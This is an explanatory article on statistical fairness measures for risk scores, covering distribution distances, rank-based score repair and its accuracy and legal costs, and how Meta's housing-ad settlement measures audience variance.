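ABPC, the area between the density curves, is twice the total variation distance. ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves, is the earth mover's distance, which equals the gap in selection rates averaged over all thresholds. Both measures are zero only when demographic parity holds at every threshold.

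The paper motivates ABPC and ABCC with two toy examples. In the first example, one group has four members who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, while all six members of the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the mean gap is 0. But a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 selects 20% of the first group and everyone in the second, a gap of 80 percentage points. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 selects 20% of the first group and nobody in the second. ABCC is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, and ABPC is 2, its maximum.

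Han and colleagues regard this model as unfair to the first group and treat the score of 0.9 as an outlier. The model is unfair to that group if the threshold is below 0.5, but above 0.5 the only person selected belongs to that group. ABCC has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, suggest splitting the total into the parts that favour each group. Here each part is 0.08, so neither group is worse off on average.

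In the second toy example, one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 selects one person from each group, so the gap in selection rates is 0. A threshold of 0.6 selects only the person with 0.65, so the gap is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, but with two people in each group, a selection rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.) The mean scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the gap in means is 0.1 even though the selection rates at 0.5 are equal. ABCC is also 0.1, because the second group's selection rate is at least as high as the first's at every threshold.

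### One threshold or all of them

The case for averaging over every threshold is strongest when the threshold is likely to change. Han and colleagues give the example of a college whose numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, point out that the company that produces a score often doesn't make the decisions based on it, as with COMPAS. Some scores, such as those used to set prices, never have a threshold.

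But many thresholds are unrealistic. A company that can afford to make a retention offer to only a few customers will never contact most of them, so it makes little difference how the model ranks customers near the bottom. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, call ABPC and ABCC "too rigid" for this reason. They start the integral at the lowest threshold $\tau$ that the organisation might use:

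$$\text{ABCC}_\tau = \int_\tau^1 |F_0(x) - F_1(x)|\,dx.$$

For the eight applicants from earlier (men with 48, 49, 51 and 52, women with 20, 30, 70 and 80), the full distance is 0.235 once the scores are divided by 100. Half of it comes from low thresholds, where women do worse. If the employer never selects anyone below 0.6, the restricted distance is 0.075, and all of it comes from thresholds where men do worse. The restricted distance covers a narrower range of thresholds, so its smaller value doesn't show that the system is fairer. Dividing it by the range's width of 0.4 gives an average gap of about 19 percentage points, not much less than the 23.5 for the full range.

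De Vos and colleagues argue that a restricted test could satisfy anti-discrimination law equally well, since people outside the range get the same result either way. They also expect a model to predict better if it has to equalise only part of its scores. The weak point is the choice of $\tau$, because an employer could start hiring more people than it planned, or sell its model to someone with a different threshold.

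*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) offers a version that is easier to explain. The developer chooses a list of thresholds and requires every group to have the same share of scores below each one. This requirement resembles New York's median rule when the list has one threshold and becomes full demographic parity when it includes every possible score.

If an organisation really does have one fixed threshold and nobody sees the scores, the gap in selection rates at that threshold is enough.

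### Changing the scale

A vendor could reduce ABCC without changing any decisions. In the second toy example, it could replace the scores 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 with 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.91. The order stays the same and a threshold of 0.5 still selects the same people, but ABCC falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This happens because the new scale narrows the score ranges where the groups' cumulative curves differ and widens the range between them, where the curves coincide.

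Han and colleagues themselves say a good measure should not change under this kind of transformation. ABPC meets their requirement, but ABCC does not. Becker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could use the trick to hide bias, and they propose a measure based on ranks. Pick a person at random from the whole population, select everyone who ranks higher, and record the gap in selection rates. The average gap over all such choices is

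$$\int_0^1 \big|F_0(F^{-1}(r)) - F_1(F^{-1}(r))\big|\,dr,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative curve for everyone together and $r$ is a rank from 0 to 1. In the toy example, the four possible choices give gaps of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the measure is 0.25 on both scales.

Ranks are the better choice when the score is used only to put people in order, and *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) recommends a rank-based measure for this. When the size of the score matters, ranks discard relevant information. If an insurer charges customers in proportion to their scores, a difference between 0.10 and 0.11 is much less serious than one between 0.35 and 0.45, even though the difference in rank is the same.

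### Estimating distances from samples

To calculate ABPC, an auditor must estimate a smooth density curve from a list of scores. Han and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each person's score and adds up the bumps. The auditor must choose the width of the bumps carefully, because wide bumps blur real differences between the groups and narrow ones turn chance differences into separate peaks. ABCC doesn't require this choice, because the auditor can count the people below each score.

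ABPC also needs more data than ABCC. According to the paper's error bounds, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many people for ABPC, compared with about 100 times as many for ABCC.

The paper's results on celebrity photographs suggest that ABPC estimates can be badly wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, no score can move further than 1, so ABCC can't exceed half of ABPC. But for one plain network the paper reports an ABCC of 44.11 and an ABPC of 46.70, when the ABPC should be at least 88.22. Part of the shortfall may come from the published code, which ignores any part of a bump that extends below 0 or above 1.

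Another approach trains a classifier to estimate the ratio between density curves directly, without estimating each curve first. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) found that a few extreme probabilities could distort the fairness score, and that different classifiers gave different scores. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 generally brought the scores closer.

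ABCC tends to be too high in small samples. Suppose two groups have the same distribution, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true distance is 0, but two random samples of 50 people each will differ by chance, and the measured distance will average about 0.063. With 5,000 people in each sample, it will average about 0.006. An auditor who used ABCC to rank companies by fairness would therefore tend to rank small ones too low.

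The gap in mean scores has a similar bias if the auditor ignores its sign, averaging about 0.046 for the same samples of 50. If the auditor keeps the sign, chance differences in opposite directions cancel out over repeated audits. This can't happen with ABCC, which is never negative.

Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, show that the average sampled distance is at least as large as the true one. They also provide confidence intervals and a test for variants that raise each movement to a power above 1, such as its square. The test starts from the assumption that the groups are too far apart, and the system passes only if the data show otherwise. For the squared version, with $n$ people in one group and $m$ in the other, it passes if

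$$W_2^2 < \Delta_0^2 - 1.645\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}},$$

where $W_2$ is the measured distance, $\Delta_0$ is the largest acceptable one, and $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the result varies between samples. The figure 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly passing a system at about 5%.

Suppose both groups have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, the measured distance is 0.3 and the limit is 0.5. Then $\hat\sigma$ is about 0.6. The squared distance is 0.09, so the system passes with 100 people in each group, where the right-hand side is 0.11, and fails with 50, where it is 0.05. A small sample therefore makes it harder for the vendor to pass, which reverses the usual incentive. In the significance test that researchers applied to the pymetrics data, a small sample made adverse impact harder to find.

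### Audits that change with the sample or the hardware

Averages are also unstable across samples. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) used eight datasets to study how much the gap in selection rates and two comparisons of error rates vary from sample to sample. In one experiment, they trained a model once and calculated the measures on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. The results varied widely, especially for a dataset of home-equity loan applications.

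If a model selects half of each group and the sample has 500 people from each, the measured gap in selection rates will be within about 6 percentage points of the true one 95% of the time. If one group has only 100 of the 1,000 people, the margin is about 10 points. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that small groups often made it impossible to say with any certainty whether a model was unfair. It recommends reporting each group's result with its own confidence interval, instead of a single difference. This works better for averages than for ABCC, which is defined only as a comparison between groups.

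The same model can give different results for the same people. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records and threshold fixed and changed how precisely the computer did its calculations. Slightly coarser rounding changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 of those decisions changed on both chips. The changes altered none of the audit verdicts under the tests Zhang and Chu had planned.

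Much coarser rounding, which companies use to run large models cheaply, sometimes changed whether a model passed a fairness test. After such rounding, one larger language model that predicted whether people were employed selected 54% of them instead of 45%. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points, which brought it under a limit of 5. But when Zhang and Chu had both versions select the same number of people, the rounded one failed. The gap had narrowed because the rounded model selected more people at a fixed threshold. Raising everyone's score by the same amount could have a similar effect while leaving ABCC unchanged. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed in any of their tests.

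Future applicants may also differ from those in the audit. Ehyaei and colleagues propose to calculate the largest gap that could arise if the population changed by a limited amount. They measure this change with the Wasserstein distance, the family to which earth mover's distance belongs, but they use it to compare today's population with a possible future one, not men with women. If $P$ is today's data and $Q$ is a possible future population, a system passes when

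$$\max_{W(P,Q)\,\le\,\delta} |\text{gap}(Q)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ limits how much the population may change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap. In the strictest version, nobody's characteristics may change by more than $\delta$, so only people close to the threshold can get a different result. Among the eight applicants, a threshold of 50 selects two men and two women, and the gap is 0. But if every score could change by up to three points, all four men might pass or all four might fail, while the women's results would stay the same, so the worst-case gap is 50 percentage points.

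The worst-case figure catches a weakness that the ordinary gap misses, but it can be very pessimistic. Two groups with identical distributions would also fail if many people were close to the threshold, because the calculation can push one group up and the other down. In a test on the home-equity data, the figure was usually higher than the true gap, as intended.

Fairness is especially difficult to certify when one group is a small minority. Ehyaei and colleagues give a simple check, which divides the share of people close to the threshold by the smaller group's share of the population and adds the result to the measured gap. If 2% of people are close to the threshold, the check adds 4 percentage points when the two groups are equally large and 20 when the smaller group makes up 10% of the population.

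## Making whole score distributions equal, and what it does to individuals

A developer can also leave a trained model unchanged and adjust its scores so that every group has the same distribution. The idea grew out of work on changing the data. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed altering applicants' other attributes until nobody could predict an applicant's group from them. They left the recorded outcomes unchanged so that a model could still learn from them. If the altered data contain no information about who is a woman, a program that uses only those data cannot select women at a lower rate than men.

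They also connected predictability to the four-fifths rule. Suppose a program selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and someone guesses that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. The guesses are wrong for 50% of the men and 30% of the women, an average error of 40%. If the program selected 37.5% of men instead, the impact ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the average error would be 46.25%. So if no method can guess sex from the data with an average error below 46.25%, no program that uses those data and selects 30% of women can break the four-fifths rule. For an employer that selects 2% of women, the threshold is 49.75%, and such a guarantee is very hard to get because random guessing already has an error of 50%.

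### Averaging the scores at each rank

For scores, there is a simple recipe. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, showed that it equalises the distributions with the least possible loss of accuracy. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently reached a similar result. For each person, the developer

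1. takes the model's original score,
2. finds the person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group that scores no higher,
3. looks up the score at that rank in every group, and
4. averages those scores, weighting each group by its share of the population.

If $f(x,s)$ is the original score of person $x$ in group $s$, $F_s$ turns a score into a rank within group $s$, $Q_{s'}$ turns a rank into a score in group $s'$, and $p_{s'}$ is that group's share of the population, the new score is

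$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big).$$

For the eight applicants, both groups have a weight of one half:

| Rank in group | Man's score | Woman's score | New score for both | Man's change | Woman's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48 | 20 | 34 | −14 | +14 |
| Second lowest | 49 | 30 | 39.5 | −9.5 | +9.5 |
| Second highest | 51 | 70 | 60.5 | +9.5 | −9.5 |
| Highest | 52 | 80 | 66 | +14 | −14 |

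Men and women now have identical distributions, so their selection rates are equal at every threshold.

When one group is larger, the smaller group's scores have to move further. Chzhen and colleagues give the example of salaries. Suppose three quarters of employees belong to a majority group, and that at some rank the market pays them $60,000 but pays minority employees $40,000. The new salary is $55,000 for both, so the minority employee gains $15,000 and each majority employee loses $5,000. One employee from each group would now cost $110,000 instead of $100,000, as Chzhen and colleagues point out, but the total payroll doesn't change, because there are three majority employees for every minority employee.

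The recipe needs only a sample of scores from each group, not data on how people performed. Chzhen and colleagues split each sample in half, use one half to find ranks and the other to look up scores, and add a tiny random amount to each score to break ties. The result is only approximately fair, because a sample gives imperfect ranks. With 10,000 people from each group, they guarantee that the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold will be at most 6 percentage points on average. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point would take 360,000 people per group, though the actual gap will often be smaller than the guarantee. The guarantee holds however bad the original model is, because it concerns only the equality of the distributions.

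### What equal distributions cost in accuracy

The central theorem expresses the loss of accuracy as a transport cost. If $\nu_s$ is the distribution of original scores in group $s$, then

$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}} E\big[(f-g)^2\big] = \min_{\nu} \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\nu_s, \nu).$$

The left side is the smallest mean squared change in scores that achieves full demographic parity. On the right, $W_2^2$ is the squared version of earth mover's distance, and $\nu$ is the distribution that all groups share. The best $\nu$ is called the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of weighted centre of the groups' distributions. The rank averages produce exactly this distribution.

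With two groups, the mean squared change in score is $p_1 p_2\, W_2^2(\nu_1,\nu_2)$. Among the eight applicants, pairing men and women by rank gives squared distances of 784, 361, 361 and 784, which average 572.5. Each group is half of the applicants, so $p_1 p_2 = 1/4$ and the mean squared change is about 143. The table gives the same result, since half the changes are 14 points and half are 9.5, and their squares average about 143. The typical change is the square root of this, about 12 points.

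If the original scores were the best possible predictions from the available data, the repair raises the model's mean squared error by exactly this amount, 143. That is a large increase here. Giving everybody a score of 50 would also satisfy demographic parity and would raise the error by 326, so the repair loses 44% as much accuracy as ignoring the data entirely.

The rule for averaging depends on squaring the errors. If the developer minimised the average absolute change instead, and men outnumbered women, the solution would leave every man's score unchanged and give each woman the score of the man at her rank. Squaring penalises large changes heavily, so it spreads the adjustment over both groups.

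As with biased arrest data, lower measured accuracy isn't necessarily a real loss. In their salary example, Chzhen and colleagues measure error against current market pay, which they say may be discriminatory. The theorem can't be used to tell whether that pay is discriminatory.

An organisation can also first limit how far total cost may rise above its minimum, then look for the decision that brings the groups' outcomes closest together. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024) take this approach in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*. It covers many decisions besides scoring people, but they prove that the general problem is computationally hard, whereas averaging by rank requires little more than sorting.

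### Similar people, different scores

The repair can push similar individuals far apart. The men who originally scored 49 and 51 now score 39.5 and 60.5, a gap of 21 points instead of two. With a threshold of 60, the second man passes and the first fails by a wide margin. This happens because the men's original scores were bunched together, so a two-point difference in score was a large difference in rank.

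The repair can also reverse the order of people from different groups. Before the repair, the best man scored 52 and the second-best woman scored 70. After it, he scores 66 and she scores 60.5, so an employer with a threshold of 65 would accept him and reject her.

A milder version of the problem arises even if the groups are equally spread out. Suppose three men score 60, 70 and 80 and three women score 50, 60 and 70. The repair gives both groups 55, 65 and 75. The distances within each group are unchanged, but the man who scored 60 gets 55 and the woman who scored 60 gets 65.

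Defenders reply that the repair never changes the order within a group, so a woman who scored higher than another woman still does. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, describe this as fairness based on relative similarity, meaning that people with similar positions in their own group get similar results. In their example, a college predicts applicants' grades from test scores, then gives a man and a woman at the same percentile of their sex the average of their two predictions. They argue that minimising the loss of accuracy also prevents an organisation from choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another.

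That defence assumes that the original model ranks people correctly within each group, and that people with the same rank in different groups are equally deserving. The first assumption fails in the earlier example of women scored in reverse order of merit, where the distributions are already equal and the repair does nothing. The second is plausible if the market underpays one group for the same skills. It is much less plausible for the eight applicants, because it implies that the woman who scored 80 is no more deserving than the man who scored 52.

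### How much repair individual fairness allows

Xu and Strohmer also prove that the conflict is general. If similarity is measured by original score, a man and a woman with the same score are at distance zero, so individual fairness permits no difference in their outcomes. Multiplying the permitted difference by a constant leaves it at zero. But unless the groups' score distributions were already equal, the best repair must treat men and women differently at some score. Even a partial repair violates individual fairness, and adding random noise that averages zero doesn't fix this, because the expected outcomes still differ.

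They get a more positive result from a looser requirement, that any two people whose original scores are within $\varepsilon$ of each other must end up within $\delta$. If no score moves by more than $L$, the repaired scores of two such people can differ by at most $\varepsilon + 2L$, because each score can move at most $L$ away from the other. The full repair is therefore acceptable whenever

$$L \le \frac{\delta - \varepsilon}{2}.$$

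Among the eight applicants, the largest move is 14 points, so people who started within 2 points of each other are guaranteed only to end up within 30. If the employer insists on a limit of 16 points, it can move each score only part of the way. The permitted fraction is $(\delta-\varepsilon)/2L$, here 14 ÷ 28, or one half. The men who scored 49 and 51 then get 44.25 and 55.75, which are 11.5 points apart.

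Half the repair halves the earth mover's distance between men and women, from 23.5 to 11.75. But the loss of accuracy is only a quarter as large, about 36 instead of 143, because halving a change divides its square by four. The first steps towards equal distributions therefore lose the least accuracy, and an organisation that won't accept the full loss can still make substantial progress. Xu and Strohmer show that moving every score the same fraction of the way preserves the most accuracy at any intermediate level of inequality.

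The guarantee is weaker on real data. Xu and Strohmer tested it on records of 20,454 American law students, whom they divided into white and non-white, and used a linear model to predict grades. Their bound on the largest possible change in a student's predicted grade was 0.959, so full repair would guarantee only that two students with the same original prediction ended up within 1.92 of each other. The bound is deliberately cautious, and most students' predictions changed far less, but a rule meant to protect each individual has to cover the worst case.

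### The legal problem of adjusting scores by group

An organisation must know an applicant's group before it can apply the recipe, and American law makes that a serious obstacle. Feldman and colleagues explain that the law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which means intentional or direct discrimination. A repair that reduces disparate impact can amount to disparate treatment.

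Employment is the clearest case. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported job seekers' test results as percentiles within their own racial group, much like the second step of the recipe. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that repaired its test scores by rank would very probably break that law, even if the repair balanced the results.

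In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also limited what employers may do after seeing unequal results. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have been promoted, and the white and Hispanic firefighters who sued the city won. The court held that before discarding results for such a reason, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Redesigning a test before anyone takes it is legally much safer than changing the scores afterwards.

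### Different pairings, same distributions

Averaging by rank is one of many ways to equalise two distributions. Kim and colleagues prove that every model with equal distributions implicitly pairs people across groups and gives each pair the same score. Conversely, any such pairing can produce a model with equal distributions.

Suppose a developer pairs four men with four women, matching the man who scored 48 with the woman who scored 80, 49 with 70, 51 with 30 and 52 with 20, and gives each pair its average. The new scores are 64, 59.5, 40.5 and 36 in both groups, but the men's order is reversed. The lowest-scoring man now has 64 and the highest-scoring man has 36. The mean squared change is about 183, only 28% more than the minimum of 143 across the 24 possible pairings. When one group's scores are bunched together, a small tolerance for extra error can allow a model that ranks that group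 backwards.

Kim and colleagues therefore let the developer choose the pairing. In their main version, the computer pairs men and women whose characteristics are as similar as possible, such as their age and marital status. The model then learns to predict well while keeping down the average difference between the scores of paired people,

$$\Delta\text{MDP} = E\,\big|f(x,s) - f(T(x),s')\big|,$$

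where $T(x)$ is the person paired with $x$. Whatever the pairing, neither the gap in mean scores nor the earth mover's distance can exceed this figure. If paired people resemble each other, they will also tend to belong to the same smaller groups, such as married people or the over-60s, so the model is less likely to be unfair within those groups.

The experiments bear this out to some extent. Kim and colleagues compared matching with three other methods: a penalty on the gap in mean scores, an adversarial network, and "reduction", which repeatedly retrains a classifier under a fairness constraint. They tuned all four to the same overall gap between the mean scores of men and women. On Dutch census data, the gaps in selection rates between men and women were:

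| People | Reduction | Mean-gap penalty | Adversarial | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 25.8 points | 37.2 points | 23.7 points | 20.4 points |
| Unmarried | 6.1 points | 13.1 points | 9.5 points | 6.8 points |

Matching did best among married people and came a close second among unmarried people, but a gap of 20 points is still far from equal treatment. On German credit data, the gap among younger people was 7.7 points with matching, 11.8 with reduction and 12.2 with the adversarial network. Matching also produced the fewest extreme gaps when Kim and colleagues tested 1,000 random subsets of each of four datasets.

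They then changed only each person's recorded sex and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. On the Adult income data, the prediction stayed the same for 93.5% of people with matching and for 90% to 91.5% with the other methods. The paper reports that matching was consistently best on this test, but it also reports 97.2% for matching and 97.8% for the mean-gap penalty on a bank marketing dataset.

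Matching people by their characteristics can reduce accuracy somewhat, because two people with similar characteristics may have had different outcomes. A second version also tries to pair people with the same recorded outcome. On the Adult data, with the gap in selection rates held at 3.3 points, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% and slightly narrowed the differences in error rates between men and women. But the paired people are then less alike in other ways, which weakens the protection for smaller groups.

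Kim and colleagues also compared matching with a method by Gordaliza and colleagues that, similar to Feldman's original proposal, aligns the two groups' data before training. Matching was more accurate on all four datasets, by 2 percentage points on Adult and 0.2 on the bank data. Altering the data permanently removes some information, whereas matching leaves the data intact and uses the pairs only as a penalty.

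An auditor can use the pairs to inspect a finished model. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues pair people whose outcomes are most alike, then measure how different the paired people are. In the reverse-order example, this method would pair the best-qualified man with the least-qualified woman, which would reveal the problem if the auditor can measure qualifications.

### Parity among people with the same income

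Equal overall outcomes can also hide unequal treatment of people in similar circumstances. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give the example of a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women:

| Income | Share of men | Share of women | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
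| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At every income level, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan. The overall rates are equal only because the women earn more. Conditional demographic parity rules this out by requiring outcomes to be independent of group among people who share a legitimate factor, here income.

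The two requirements can conflict. If the lender approved 70% of high earners, 50% of medium earners and 30% of low earners, regardless of sex, it would approve 60% of women and 40% of men. The men's impact ratio would be 0.67, so the lender would fail the four-fifths test even though it treated people with the same income equally. Someone therefore has to decide which factors are legitimate, and Ghassemi and colleagues leave that to the user. The choice is contentious when a factor may itself reflect discrimination, as income often does.

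A lender could achieve conditional parity by using only income in its model, but the predictions might be very poor. It could also repair the scores separately at each income level, but with many levels there would be too few people in each. Ghassemi and colleagues instead train one model on all the data, with a penalty on the differences between groups at each level. In their simpler method, FairLeap, the penalty is a weighted average of the distances between the two groups' outcomes. In the lending example, this average would be 0.2 whatever the weights.

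Their other measure compares the groups by transport but forbids movement between income levels. As defined in the paper, it would be infinite for the lending example, because men and women have different incomes, so some movement between levels is unavoidable. FairBiT, the training method based on this measure, replaces the ban with a large finite penalty. Ghassemi and colleagues report that their methods generally balanced fairness and performance better than the alternatives they tested.

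Both methods require data on people's sex during training but not when the model makes a decision. A man and a woman with identical data therefore get identical scores, which avoids the most direct legal objection to repair by rank.

### Parity only at the top

An organisation that cares only about high scores can equalise just that part of the score distributions. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require the distributions to match only above a threshold $\alpha$, and fix the share $p$ of every group that must fall at or below it. Their examples are a hospital that monitors high-risk patients and an agency that gives subsidised housing to the applicants at the top of its list.

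The best rule is a modified version of the rank recipe. People in the bottom share $p$ of their group keep their original scores, capped at $\alpha$. Everyone else gets the average of the groups' scores at their rank, raised to just above $\alpha$ if necessary.

Suppose the employer of the eight applicants chooses a threshold of 60 and wants half of each group above it. In each group, the highest scorer gets 66 and the second-highest gets 60.5, as in the full repair. The men who scored 48 and 49 and the women who scored 20 and 30 keep their scores. Selection rates are then equal at every threshold of 60 or higher. The mean squared change is about 72, half that of the full repair, and the men who scored 49 and 51 end up 11.5 points apart instead of 21.

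The result depends heavily on $p$. If the employer wants only a quarter of each group above 60, the best man and the best woman both get 66, and everyone else must score 60 or below. The woman who scored 70 drops to 60 and loses her place, although she originally scored 18 points higher than the man who gets in. The problem is harder for the hospital, because if one group really is sicker, equal shares above the threshold would deny monitoring to some of its high-risk patients.

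## Meta's housing ads: a distribution distance in a legal settlement

The US government has used a distance between distributions to settle a discrimination case. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that the software that determined who saw housing ads relied partly on race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, or VRS, to make the audience that sees a housing ad resemble the audience eligible to see it.

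Meta had already limited advertisers' targeting options under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Around that time, according to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), outside researchers began raising concerns about delivery, the stage at which Meta's software chooses which of the targeted people see an ad. A landlord can target men and women equally and still reach mostly women.

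### How VRS adjusts bids

Delivery depends on auctions. Whenever Meta has space to show a user an ad, it compares all the ads aimed at that user and picks the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the calculation, which with the multiplier $m$ that VRS adds becomes

$$\text{value} = m \times \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

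The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose the bid is 5, the quality score is 0.02, and Meta predicts that a woman has a 2% chance of clicking and a man has a 1% chance. Without VRS, $m$ is 1, so the ad is worth 0.12 for her and 0.07 for him. If the best rival ad is worth 0.10 in both auctions, she sees the housing ad and he doesn't. Raising $m$ to 1.7 for the man brings the ad's value to 0.105, so he sees it too.

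VRS uses the latest measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the user in the auction to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to its target. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex, so it can work only if the summary contains information that correlates with race and sex.

### What "variance" means here

The settlement's "variance" is unrelated to the statistical measure of spread with the same name. Meta first calculates a baseline for each ad. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days, then works out what share of all those ad views went to each group. An ad view, or impression, is one display of an ad to one user. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of the baseline and $d_g$ is its share of the housing ad's own impressions, then

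$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

Meta calculates this once for sex, with two groups, and once for race, with four. For example:

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline | 60% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| Share of the ad's impressions | 66% | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| Difference | 6 points | 1 point | 5 points | 0 |

The differences add up to 12 points, so the variance is 6%. Even at that level, Black users saw this ad only 0.53 times as often as white users, relative to the baseline. Meta could show an ad to nobody in a group that makes up 10% of the baseline, and the variance could still be only 10%, the looser of the settlement's two limits. The variance is also 10% if men and women each make up half of the baseline and an ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women. Men's rate is then two thirds of women's, which would fail the four-fifths rule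 in hiring.

Variance compares the demographic make-up of two audiences, whereas earlier examples compared men's scores with women's. A variance of zero means only that each group sees the ad equally often on average, relative to the number of ads it normally sees. Variance combines several group averages into one number and does not measure how impressions are spread within a group.

### Why the reviewer calls it earth mover's distance

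The settlement required an independent reviewer, and Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) calls the measure earth mover's distance but uses the formula for total variation distance. Both names are correct if all categories are equally far apart.

Set the distance between any two different races to 1. The cost of turning one distribution into the other is then simply the share of impressions that has to change category. In each category, the most that can stay where it is is the smaller of $e_g$ and $d_g$, so the least possible cost is

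$$1 - \sum_g \min(e_g, d_g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

The two sides are equal because $|e_g - d_g| = e_g + d_g - 2\min(e_g, d_g)$ and each set of shares sums to 1. In the example, 60 + 17 + 7 + 10 = 94% can stay, and the remaining 6% has to move.

Races can't be placed on a scale as test scores can, and a rule that treated some races as closer together than others would be hard to defend. The choice of name therefore doesn't affect the results, but a reader who knows earth mover's distance from its use with scores might expect more from the measure than it provides.

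### Targets and results

The settlement doesn't require every ad to have a low variance. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets that rose during 2023 and then stayed at these levels:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
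| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta met every target in force in the following periods. The figures are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 56.7% |
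| May–August 2023 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 81.0% | 61.6% |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% | 86.9% | 82.3% | 63.4% |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 68.8% |

The results for race improved steadily, but in the last of these periods about one ad in seven still had a racial variance above 10%. In 2023, the figures covered only ads that started and finished within the same four-month period, which left out long campaigns. From 2024, they covered every ad that finished in the period.

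Meta met some of the early targets only narrowly. In late 2023, 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%. Guidehouse also reported a fault in the software that samples eligible users to calculate the baseline. About one in ten samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse calculated that even the largest likely effect of this fault would not have pushed Meta below a target, but it extrapolated from data covering only the last five weeks of the period.

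### What the reviewer could not check

Guidehouse's coverage figures were always less than a tenth of a percentage point from Meta's. This is limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta had supplied. It had no records of individual users or impressions. To test the steps before this calculation, Guidehouse invented a dataset, which by 2024 had 10 million users and 10,000 ads, and compared Meta's processing of the data with its own. This test can reveal a mistake in the method, but it can't show whether Meta's totals for real ads are right.

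Guidehouse did check the real data for problems. In mid-2024, Meta's impression totals by sex and by race differed by more than 20% for 1.67% of ads, mainly because some users' sex or location was unknown. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if all these ads had failed. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% limit dropped from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

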